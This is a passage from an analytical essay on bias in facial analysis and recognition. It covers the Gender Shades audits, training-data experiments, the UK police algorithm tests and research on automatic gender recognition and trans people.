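Buolamwini's two findings, the skewed benchmarks and the uneven error rates, matter more together than apart. Suppose that a system has an error rate of 34.7% on darker women and 0.8% on everyone else. If darker women are a share *s* of the people in the test, then

overall error rate = 0.347*s* + 0.008(1 − *s*).

| Share of darker women | As in | Overall accuracy |
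|---|---|---|
| 0% | A test with none | 99.2% |
| 4.4% | IJB-A | 97.7% |
| 7.4% | Adience | 96.7% |
| 21.3% | Pilot Parliaments | 92.0% |

The system is the same in each row. Only the mix of people changes. (A caption in the 2018 paper attributes the 4.4% to Adience, but the chart itself and the thesis's count of 22 women out of 500 both place it in IJB-A.)

A skewed benchmark can also rank systems in the wrong order. A competitor that made mistakes on 3% of every group would score 97.0% on any benchmark. With IJB-A's mix, the first system would score higher, at 97.7%, even though it makes mistakes on a third of darker women. With the parliamentarians' mix, it would trail by five points. The order reverses when darker women make up about 6.5% of the test.

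Its developers would also have little to gain from fixing the problem, because on IJB-A's mix of faces, cutting the error rate for darker-skinned women to 0.8% would raise the overall score by only 1.5 points.

Disaggregated evaluation would reveal the failure in any of these tests except the one with no darker women. But with only 22 darker women, a true error rate of 34.7% could easily produce a measured rate anywhere between about 15% and 55%. With the roughly 271 darker women in the parliamentary benchmark, the range narrows to about 29% to 40%. In Buolamwini's own data, every system correctly labelled all 11 darker women in Sweden's parliament, so a test on Sweden alone would have suggested that the systems worked perfectly on darker women.

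The 92.0% and 97.7% accuracy figures each depend on the mix of people tested, and neither mix is likely to match the customers of a given shop or the passengers at a given airport. A buyer who has the error rate for each group can estimate the system's accuracy for their own mix.

### Faces that never reach the test

Some of the skew in benchmarks comes from the face detectors their makers use to collect pictures, since any face a detector misses is left out of the dataset. MegaFace's makers used a detector called HeadHunter to select a million images from Flickr, and LFW's makers used the older Viola–Jones detector.

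The missed faces affect the test in two ways. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a detector misses 100 of 500 darker faces and 10 of 500 lighter ones. The darker share of the benchmark drops modestly, from 50% to 45%. The missing faces are also probably the hardest ones, such as those in poor light. Suppose a gender classifier would be wrong on 50 of the 100 missing darker faces and on 40 of the 400 that remain. Its real error rate on darker faces is 18% (90 of 500), but its error rate on the benchmark would be 10% (40 of 400). Disaggregated evaluation can't correct this, because the missing faces are also absent from the results for darker faces.

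Buolamwini points out that researchers who then train new systems on the dataset may pass on the detector's blind spots. Skew can also have other sources. IJB-A's makers avoided using a detector specifically to limit bias, yet 79.6% of the subjects in their dataset were lighter-skinned.

The parliamentary benchmark avoided this problem during collection, since Buolamwini took the photographs from official websites, but the problem returned during scoring. In her thesis, she calculated error rates only from the faces that each system detected. Her accuracy figures for each country fit together only if Face++ returned a label for 622 of the 661 African parliamentarians and 608 of the 609 Europeans, leaving 39 Africans and one European without a label. If we count those 39 as failures, Face++'s error rate for African parliamentarians rises from 15.0% to 20.0%.

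Most of the 39 were from Senegal and Rwanda, whose photographs varied more in pose and lighting, so skin colour may not be the whole reason. Still, they were left out of the results, much like the 20 people dropped from the 1,000-person test. The follow-up audit also left out undetected faces, so neither test would have penalised a program for failing to detect Buolamwini's face without a mask.

### What the companies changed

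In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their results in a version of the paper that didn't name them, and they published the full version in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its service after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. "I responded pretty much right away," Ruchir Puri, a chief scientist at IBM, told the Valley News.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added two companies: Amazon, whose Rekognition service police were by then using, and Kairos, a small face recognition company.

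| Service | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

Darker women gained the most at all three of the original companies, with error rates falling by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They still had the highest error rates at each company, and lighter men the lowest. Overall accuracy rose too, so the companies did not have to sacrifice one group to help another. Microsoft and Face++ nearly closed the gap between their best and worst groups, reducing it to 1.5 and 3.6 points respectively. IBM roughly halved its gap, from 34.4 to 16.7 points.

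Naming companies in public may have made them improve. The timing supports this, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the 2018 study when they announced their updates. But Buolamwini and Raji had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so we can't tell whether those two had also been improving. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the first three weren't chosen at random.

The companies may also have tuned their systems to this benchmark. The researchers had not shared it, but their paper described it in enough detail for someone to rebuild it from the same government websites. A retest on new faces with a similar mix would have shown whether the systems had improved generally or only on the benchmark.

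IBM's own retest shows how much the scoring rules matter. On its copy of the benchmark, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, against the auditors' figure of 17.0%. IBM counted only the results in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors took whichever label had the higher score. In the 2017 test, IBM's software had been least confident about darker women, so a strict threshold would probably remove more of them than of any other group. Leaving uncertain cases unlabelled may be sensible in a real product, but a buyer would also need to know what share of each group gets no label, and an error rate calculated from the remaining cases doesn't include that.

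### Amazon's objections

Amazon rejected the audit. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, called it misleading and made four main objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

1. The audit tested facial analysis, which estimates characteristics such as gender, and not facial recognition, which matches faces and is what police use.
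2. It used an old version of Rekognition, which Amazon had improved significantly in November 2018.
3. It did not state a confidence threshold. Amazon recommends 99% for police work.
4. Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images, covering men and women from six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also raised the first objection, complaining in *Note to Press* (2019) that news headlines had conflated the two technologies. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, since a 31.4% error rate at guessing gender doesn't directly measure how often a system would match a suspect to the wrong mugshot. Buolamwini replied that police can use gender classification to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.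 In WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, she also argues that companies should check every system that analyses faces.

Later in 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as Caucasian ones. So the problem wasn't confined to gender classification, though the rates varied a lot by algorithm. These results don't show how Rekognition would have done. Amazon said outsiders couldn't download its system, which NIST's tests required at the time.

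On the second objection, Buolamwini answered that customers may still be using older versions, and asked how many had switched. She also questioned the value of confidence scores, since software can be highly confident and wrong, and cited NIST research that people often leave default settings unchanged. The audit result is therefore a reasonable guide to what a customer using the default settings would have got in August 2018, but not to how Amazon's later version performed.

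Amazon's own test is harder to judge. It was almost ten times as large as the parliamentary benchmark and had equal numbers of men and women. But Amazon sorted people by ethnicity rather than skin type, and Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided ethnic categories because they can hide differences in skin tone. Amazon gave no error rates for individual groups in its reply, so nobody could compare its results with the auditors' figure of 31.4%.

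Around 45 researchers from industry and universities then signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, as Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reports. In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, Amazon announced a pause of at least a year in police use, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law, and IBM left the market. Microsoft later decided to retire gender classification from its face service, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. IBM and Microsoft were two of the three companies in the original audit, and both had recently improved the accuracy of the product they withdrew.

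### Limits of the study

In their photographs, most of the parliamentarians face the camera in good light, with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru called this an optimistic sample and expected higher error rates on everyday pictures, but they didn't test any. The sample has no children, because parliaments have a minimum age, and nobody from the parliaments of Asia or the Americas. It has only one photograph per person, so it can't be used to test face recognition.

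The audit uses only the gender labels "female" and "male", because the companies' products used them. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that this "reductionist view of gender" does not address transgender identities. They add that the companies did not explain whether the software was meant to identify a person's gender or their sex. In her thesis, Buolamwini goes further and writes that a binary scheme, which her audit shares with the products, erases people who fit neither category.

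The Algorithmic Justice League has stopped distributing the photographs because European data protection law now covers many of them. It has instead offered the original outputs of the companies' systems from the 2018 paper. Other researchers can use these to check the old calculations, but they would have to collect the photographs again to run the same test on newer systems.

The Fitzpatrick scale is also coarse. Three of its six types cover people who would usually be seen as White, leaving three for most of the world. Buolamwini notes that its descriptions poorly fit people of Asian origin with fair skin and dark eyes, and calls the scale only a starting point. In 2022, Google released a ten-shade alternative, developed with the sociologist Ellis Monk, that has a wider choice of darker tones. The following year, William Thong and colleagues at Sony proposed also measuring how red or yellow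 skin is, because two people can be equally light or dark and still look quite different. Both methods would distinguish skin colours more finely than Buolamwini's two groups, but they would not have revealed the New Zealand passport system's problem with eye shape.

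## Do missing faces cause the errors?

Gender Shades did not test why the three commercial services made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and none of the companies had disclosed its training data. The usual explanation, that the training data contained too few darker-skinned women, is plausible, but Buolamwini measured the skew in benchmarks, not in the companies' training data. The companies' later improvement doesn't establish the cause either, because an outsider can't separate the effect of new training data from the effect of a new design.

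Researchers have tested this explanation by training the same software on different mixes of faces, and by changing one thing about the faces, such as skin tone, while keeping the software the same. The training experiments below are about face matching (verification and identification), while most of the experiments that change faces are about gender classification. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats the two tasks as separate lines of research, and a cause found for one need not apply to the other. For example, a short haircut might lead software to label a woman as a man without making two photographs of her harder to match.

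### Face matching: training on one group

Matching software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and accepts the pair as showing the same person if the score is above a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the software accepts a fixed share of pairs showing different people, and then report the share of same-person pairs it accepts.

Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, used 102,942 police mugshots from Pinellas County, Florida, to compare three commercial systems, two simple methods that don't learn from training data, and one system they could retrain. They set each system to wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people. All three commercial systems did worst on women, Black people and those aged 18 to 30. So did the two methods that don't learn from training data, so they can't have picked up a bias from skewed training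 data.

They then retrained their own system on one group at a time. It did about five percentage points better on Black faces when trained only on Black people than when trained only on White and Hispanic people. Training only on the group being tested also beat training on equal numbers from each group, by nearly 2 points for Black faces and 1.5 for White faces. So the mix of training faces mattered. But the system trained on equal numbers still did worse on Black faces than on White ones, and training only on women was no better for women than training on both sexes.

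Klare and colleagues concluded that some groups are inherently harder to recognise. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because both untrained methods used a commercial product to find the eyes, and that product may have worked better on some groups. Every method also received the same photographs, so a camera that recorded dark skin poorly would have made all of them less accurate on people with dark skin.

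Klare and colleagues also describe a 2006 NIST test in which algorithms from East Asia did better on Asian faces than Western algorithms did, and Western algorithms did better on White faces. Alice O'Toole and others suggested that the developers had trained on different populations. This fits the missing-faces explanation, but nobody varied the training data, and the two sets of developers may also have differed in other ways.

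Measured accuracy also depends on who is in the test. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2012), in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, found that it changed substantially with the race of the people in the non-matching pairs, which show two different people. The same software could therefore appear more or less accurate on a group without any change to its training.

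### Face matching: balancing the training data

If missing faces were the whole cause, training on equal numbers from each group should produce roughly equal accuracy. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues tested this for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). They trained software on a collection with 7,000 people from each of four groups and tested it on 6,000 face pairs from each group in Racial Faces in the Wild. Training on a single group gave the following accuracy with ArcFace, usually the best of their four methods.

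| Trained only on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Accuracy on African faces ranged from 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, to 85.5%, depending only on whose faces were in the training data. This is strong evidence that leaving a group out of the training data can cause errors. However, the software did better on Asian and Indian faces after training on African or Caucasian faces than after training on faces from the same group.

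Gwilliam and colleagues then trained on 89 mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. With equal shares, accuracy was 71.7% on African faces, 71.7% on Asian faces, 75.3% on Indian faces and 80.7% on Caucasian faces. Accuracy was also highest on Caucasian faces in every mix where each group supplied 20% to 40% of the people.

They measured unfairness as the variance of the four accuracy figures. It was 13.5 with equal shares and 8.2 when the African share rose to 30%, with almost no change in average accuracy. They concluded that a skewed dataset can be fairer than a balanced one. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because the variance fluctuates between similar mixes. It was 12.2 with a 28% African share, for example, and 9.4 with a 40% share. Variance also doesn't measure how accurate a system is, so one that is equally bad for every group has a variance of zero, the best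 possible score.

Equal numbers of people from each group don't guarantee equally useful data. The Asian and Indian training pictures tended to show larger faces, relative to the image, than the test pictures. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that adding five more pictures of each person already in the dataset almost always helped more than adding the same number of pictures of new people. A group can therefore have enough people in a dataset but too few pictures of each.

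Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, did a similar experiment with men and women. They trained software 42 times, using two large collections of photographs, three training methods and seven mixes of men and women. The table shows how their most accurate combination of data and method performed on White people in MORPH, a collection of photographs taken in controlled conditions. The software wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people.

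| Women in training data | Genuine pairs of men accepted | Genuine pairs of women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| 25% | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% |

Leaving women out of the training data doubled the share of genuine pairs of women that the software rejected, from 2.5% to 5.1%. Yet men still did better when the data was half female. Across all the tests of explicitly balanced training, men scored higher in 22 of 24 comparisons. With the best combination, the gap was smallest when 75% of the training data was female, on all four test sets. (The paper's abstract has this the wrong way round and says that the best set had more men.)

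Balancing sometimes helped a lot. With one of the simpler training methods, removing 1,677 men from a collection raised the share of genuine pairs accepted for African American women from 70.1% to 84.8%, and also raised the figure for men. With the most accurate method, though, the full collection with more men usually gave better results for both sexes. How much a shortage of women reduces accuracy can therefore depend on the training method.

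Another experiment suggests why balance isn't enough. Albiero, K.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that pictures of two different women tended to get higher similarity scores than pictures of two different men, while two pictures of the same woman tended to get lower scores than two of the same man. Both differences make women harder to match correctly. They persisted when the researchers used only pictures with neutral expressions, used only those with the head nearly level, removed those in which hair or a hat partly covered the forehead, or trained on balanced data.

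### Gender classification: changing one thing about a face

Gender Shades grouped people by skin type, but people with darker and lighter skin in the parliaments it sampled also differed in other ways. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these differences. They worked at IBM and tested IBM's product on 1,204 photographs they had collected from the same six parliaments.

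The researchers lightened the skin of darker women in the photographs and ran the classifier again. One method shifted the brightness of all the skin by the same amount, and the other matched the whole range of brightness to another person's. The researchers had counted 33 errors among the 212 darker women. Lightening their skin corrected five of these with the first method and nine with the second. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter women caused no new errors with the first method and two with the second. The researchers concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. "Minimal" is a little strong for nine corrections out of 33, but most of the errors clearly had some other cause.

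Hair seemed a likely one, since 72% of the darker women had short hair, against 46% of the lighter women.

| Accuracy of IBM's service | Darker women | Lighter women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Classifiers made more errors on both darker and lighter women when they had short hair, but they still made more errors on darker women than on lighter women with hair of the same length. Muthukumar and colleagues then built classifiers that received only the face, without the hair. The gap remained. One of these classifiers was correct for 66.3% of darker women and 80.6% of lighter women. The researchers suspected that the gap came from differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, together with makeup, which their classifier seemed to treat as a sign of being female.

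Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, controlled the faces more tightly by generating them artificially. They made 1,000 sets of eight faces, varying skin tone, hair length and apparent gender within each set while trying to keep everything else the same. Five people then rated each feature of each image, and the researchers removed unrealistic or ambiguous images. They tested two classifiers they had trained, one on CelebA and the other on the more racially balanced FairFace.

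On photographs of the parliamentarians, both classifiers did worst on darker women, as the commercial services had. Training on FairFace had not removed the pattern. But on the artificial faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, while gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup had significant effects. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were judging gender partly by hair length, and that this looked like an effect of skin colour in the parliamentarians' photographs because hair length and skin colour were correlated there.

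All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon, whose product had done badly in the follow-up audit, but they published their method in detail and discussed its flaws. The image generator was trained on mostly Caucasian faces. When it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, which could have made darker women easier to classify and hidden a real problem. The two studies also had conflicting results on hair, since cropping it out didn't close the gap in the IBM experiment.

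Neither study rules out the training data as a cause of the errors. Both changed skin tone, but a dataset with few African women also lacks their range of facial features, hairstyles and makeup. Muthukumar and colleagues still called for more diverse training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, as well as more children and possibly more old people. Both groups therefore still attribute errors to missing faces, but they think that counting by skin tone alone would not show which faces are missing. Their results also do not change the audit's finding that darker women received the wrong label more often.

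The results on skin tone apply only to gender classification, and Balakrishnan and colleagues say that extending their method to face recognition would not be straightforward. A later experiment, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), used artificial faces to test matching. With features such as age, lighting and pose controlled, three academic algorithms were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on Caucasian ones. Differences between photographs are therefore unlikely to fully explain matching errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether the algorithms had seen too few Black and East Asian faces in training.

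### Other causes, and how to tell them apart

| Possible cause | How it could produce errors | How to separate it from missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera exposure | The camera records too little detail in dark skin | Photograph the same people at several exposures and run the same software on all the pictures. If better exposure removes the errors, the software didn't need new training data |
| Image quality | One group's pictures are blurrier or taken from worse angles | Photograph everyone with the same camera in the same conditions, then blur all the pictures equally |
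| Decision threshold | One group's similarity scores run higher, so a single threshold lets through more false matches | Report both kinds of error for each group at every threshold |
| Appearance within a group | Makeup or hair makes one person's pictures differ more, or different people look more alike to the software | Keep adding members of the group to the training data. If the gap stops shrinking, something other than their number is responsible |

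Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the skin in photographs that had already been taken. This can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, so their test can't rule out bad exposure as a cause of the errors.

Image quality can have a very large effect on matching. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer's best software, trained on equal numbers of men and women, accepted 99.99% of genuine pairs of men and 99.95% of genuine pairs of women on high-quality photographs from the University of Notre Dame. On celebrity images and videos from the web, the figures for the same software were 51.7% and 27.2%. The gap between men and women grew from 0.04 to 24.5 percentage points, although the training data was the same. Image quality may not explain all of this, because the people in the images differed too.

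The threshold doesn't compete with missing data as an explanation in the same way. Too few training faces could be why strangers in one group get high similarity scores, and the threshold then determines how many of those scores become false matches. Raising the threshold can reduce these errors without fixing their source.

### What government tests found

NIST (2019) tested 189 algorithms, broke down their errors by sex, age, and race or country of birth, and recommended research into reducing the differences. False match rates were high for Asian faces, but some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian people. This again fits the idea that developers' training data matters, but NIST tested finished software, so it could not establish what caused the gaps. The results are also from an earlier generation of algorithms.

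More recent evidence comes from Britain, where police use retrospective facial recognition to compare images from sources such as CCTV with custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million images. The government commissioned a test of the algorithm, which is made by the German company Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025.

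The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used pictures of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders. When the volunteer was in the gallery and the laboratory applied no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The problem was with searches for people not in the gallery, where any match is false.

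| Threshold | Right person found, everyone | False match, White men | False match, White women | False match, Black men | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

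At 0.80, the rate for Asian people was also high, at 4.0%, against 0.04% for White people. Press reports stressed that the rate was almost 100 times higher for Black women than for White women. That ratio probably depends on a single false match in about 800 searches for White women. The difference of nearly ten percentage points is therefore a better guide, although it rests on only 60 Black women.

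The strictest threshold, 0.90, removed the false matches, but the rate of missed matches differed by race. The algorithm found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones.

The test's design makes some explanations unlikely, because all groups were photographed in the same ways, mostly in good quality, and the gallery was balanced. But the laboratory didn't report exposure by skin tone, and its test couldn't show what Cognitec had trained on. The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from the French company IDEMIA, and a second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that it has highly accurate settings with no significant difference between groups. The laboratory tested it on a similar, though not identical, set of pictures, so the photographs and the faces in them don't make a large gap inevitable. The comparison doesn't show whether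 IDEMIA succeeded through better training data or a better design. Cognitec says that later versions of its own software have much less bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

A false match affects the person in the gallery, whom police might then investigate, rather than the stranger in the CCTV picture. So the laboratory also estimated whose gallery pictures would wrongly come top if the people in the search pictures had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women, who were about 1% of the people arrested, would be 9% of the wrong top matches, while White men, who were 69% of the people arrested, would be 29%. The laboratory noted that the mix of people police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

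### How the police and government responded

The Home Office knew of the problem long before it published the results. *Police*, Jones's (2026) written ministerial answer to Parliament, says that the laboratory shared its first findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias in October 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed this a month later. Forces had complained about losing leads, as the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. These percentages don't separate the lost matches that would have been correct from those that would have been false.

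The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use. The published summary says that the police's setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of searches for Black women not in the gallery gave a false match. The summary says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances".

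The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the data protection regulator earlier. The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office planned to test the IDEMIA algorithm in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every possible match. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

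The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead, and some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting on one. Inspectors also found users searching with blurred pictures and pictures of several faces. The laboratory had mostly used clear photographs of one person, so its error rates may not match those in real searches.

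## What happens to people whose gender the dataset has no label for?

More training data can help software choose better among its labels, but it can't add a missing one. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examines how researchers who build and use automatic gender recognition (AGR) understand gender, and what that means for transgender (trans) people, whose gender differs from the sex they were assigned at birth. Many trans people are men or women, so a two-label scheme has a correct label for them, though the software may not choose it. The scheme has no correct label for nonbinary people.

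### What researchers assumed in 58 papers

Keyes describes a traditional Western view in which gender is binary (there are two genders), immutable (nobody can change theirs) and physiological (the body shows which one a person has). They looked for each assumption in papers from seven leading pattern recognition journals and conferences, chosen by how often other researchers cite them. By reading the abstracts in each archive, they found 58 relevant papers from 1995 to 2017. Some were about building gender recognition, and the rest used it only to test a more general method. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Keyes gives.

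| Papers | Binary | Immutable | Physiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on gender (28) | 26 (92.9%) | 20 (71.4%) | 23 (82.1%) |
| Gender as a test case (30) | 29 (96.7%) | 22 (73.3%) | 12 (40.0%) |
| All (58) | 55 (94.8%) | 42 (72.4%) | 35 (60.3%) |

Keyes counted a paper as treating gender as binary if the researchers wrote outright that the task was to tell men from women, or if they listed only male and female labels without mentioning that anything might be missing. Judging whether a paper treated gender as immutable took more interpretation. In one case, researchers reviewing their software's results found a picture labelled female and wrote "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes counted this because the researchers didn't consider that the person might be trans. Another team listed gender alongside age and race as "biological traits", which Keyes took to imply that nobody can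 change their gender. This is weak evidence, since the team may only have meant that all three show in a face.

Keyes coded the papers alone, so another reader might have arrived at somewhat different figures for immutability and physiology. The binary figure is more reliable because anyone can check a list of labels. Many researchers who used gender as a test case hardly discussed it, and Keyes didn't count silence as an assumption. This helps explain the low 40% figure, and it means that more researchers may have held an assumption than the table shows.

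Keyes acknowledges that the sample leaves out specialist venues but doubts that this matters, because the sampled papers agree so closely. Agreement among the most cited venues is only weak evidence about the others, though a later study of commercial products found the same two gender categories.

Keyes also read 12 papers from 2014 to 2017 in which researchers in human-computer interaction, Keyes's own field, used the software. In most of them, the researchers were studying social networks and wanted to know users' genders. None of the papers mentioned trans people or any limit in how the software models gender, even in limitations sections.

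Some teams did check the software's reliability. One reported an average confidence score of 95% for its gender labels. But a confidence score measures how much more likely the software rates one label than the other, so it can be high for someone who belongs under neither. Another team compared the labels with how people described themselves on Twitter. Of the 2,433 users whose profiles had words such as "wife" or "mom", the software labelled 82% as female. Of the 2,033 whose profiles had words such as "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86% as male. The labels therefore conflicted with the self-descriptions of 18% of the first group and 14% of the second, although some of the profile pictures may have shown someone else.

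### The harms Keyes expected

One of the three harms Keyes identifies is violence in gendered spaces. Researchers had proposed putting AGR at the entrances of bathrooms and changing rooms to alert an operator if someone of the "wrong" gender came in. The proposals leave open what the operator does next. Keyes lists the possibilities: checking the person's identity documents, which are hard to change in many places, sending them to the other bathroom, making them leave, or calling the police. People already call the police on trans people for using bathrooms, so the software would automate an existing danger. Keyes expects the risk to be greatest for trans women of colour, who face more police violence and whom the software is also more likely to misclassify, given the error rates in *Gender Shades*.

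Most of the researchers did not explain why a bathroom would need such a system. Keyes found one possible reason in a NIST report, which warned that labelling a man as a woman could let in "suspicious or threatening activity".

Another harm is misgendering, or referring to someone as the wrong gender. One team imagined a billboard that shows cars to men and dresses to women. A trans man who sees it switch to dresses as he walks up can tell that the system classified him as a woman. Keyes cites psychological research that links misgendering by people to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of being stigmatised. That research doesn't establish whether a billboard has a similar effect.

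The remaining harm is erasure, by which Keyes means perpetuating the view that trans people do not exist as a population with needs. It happens through the choices of people who adopt the software. If an architect uses automatic gender recognition (AGR) to control bathroom doors, the system has two labels, so it needs two kinds of bathroom. A bathroom for everyone would not use the system the client paid for, so the architect has a reason not to include one. A nonbinary person could then find every bathroom in the building closed to them.

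If researchers use software that returns only two genders, their data and conclusions will include only two. The software may mislabel trans users or return an unclear result, and researchers are tempted to delete users whose results are unclear. Keyes adds that even a correct label can lose information. If the software correctly labels trans women as women, someone studying how men and women behave online will still learn little about trans women's particular experience.

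Keyes argues that the tool narrows its users' thinking, and points out as evidence that all 12 teams also treated gender as binary in the rest of their work. This doesn't show whether the tool or the binary thinking came first. Keyes cites earlier reviews which found that their field usually treated gender as fixed, so researchers who already thought in terms of two genders may have picked a tool that suited them. A comparison with similar studies that didn't use the software would have helped.

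### Why Keyes rejects a trans-inclusive version

An obvious remedy is to add trans people to the data and more labels to the scheme. Keyes says that some developers have added trans people and, strictly speaking, succeeded. They doubt that any list could include every nonbinary gender, and they point out that such systems still assume that a person's looks reveal their gender. Their main argument would apply even to a system with a complete list:

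1. AGR assigns people a gender from the outside, without asking them.
2. A trans person's gender differs from the one that society assigned to them, so their own knowledge of it has to take priority over anyone else's assignment.
3. A system that assigns gender therefore denies trans people this priority, even when it happens to choose the right label.

Keyes concludes that a trans-inclusive system of this kind is "a contradiction in terms".

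The argument depends on the difference between assigning a gender and guessing one. People guess each other's genders all the time, and a guess needn't define anyone if the person can correct it. Software that guessed and accepted corrections would avoid the contradiction, but it would be fairly pointless, because it could have asked in the first place. In the uses Keyes discusses, such as doors, billboards and the analysis of profile pictures, nobody asks. The argument is convincing for those uses, but it is more about how people use the software than about the software itself.

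Keyes recommends that designers not use automatic gender recognition (AGR). Keyes wants them to ask first whether their product needs to be gendered at all, and then whether gender is what they want to know. An advertiser, for example, could look at a customer's interests instead. Keyes suggests that researchers rely on what people disclose, such as pronouns or the word "enby", an informal term for a nonbinary person. This method would miss users who disclose nothing, but it wouldn't contradict what anyone says about their own gender. Keyes also asks researchers to state what they mean by "gender".

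Keyes, who is trans and white, writes that nobody should take their article as "the trans view". They call for an audit to test the best systems on pictures of trans people of different races and find out how inaccurate the software is.

### Testing commercial services on trans people

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, carried out much of that audit a year later, though they compared genders rather than races. They first examined ten commercial image analysis services. Eight classified gender, each with exactly two categories. Seven called them male and female, while Clarifai called them "masculine" and "feminine", under the heading "gender appearance". A service could assign a label even when the two were almost equally likely. Clarifai labelled one picture of a young woman beside a statue feminine with a probability of 0.500002.

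The researchers then collected 2,450 photographs from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags, and used the poster's own hashtag as the correct label. They ran the photographs through four services that classify gender. The table shows the true positive rate, which is the share of each group that the software labeled correctly, or 100% minus the error rate.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
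|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

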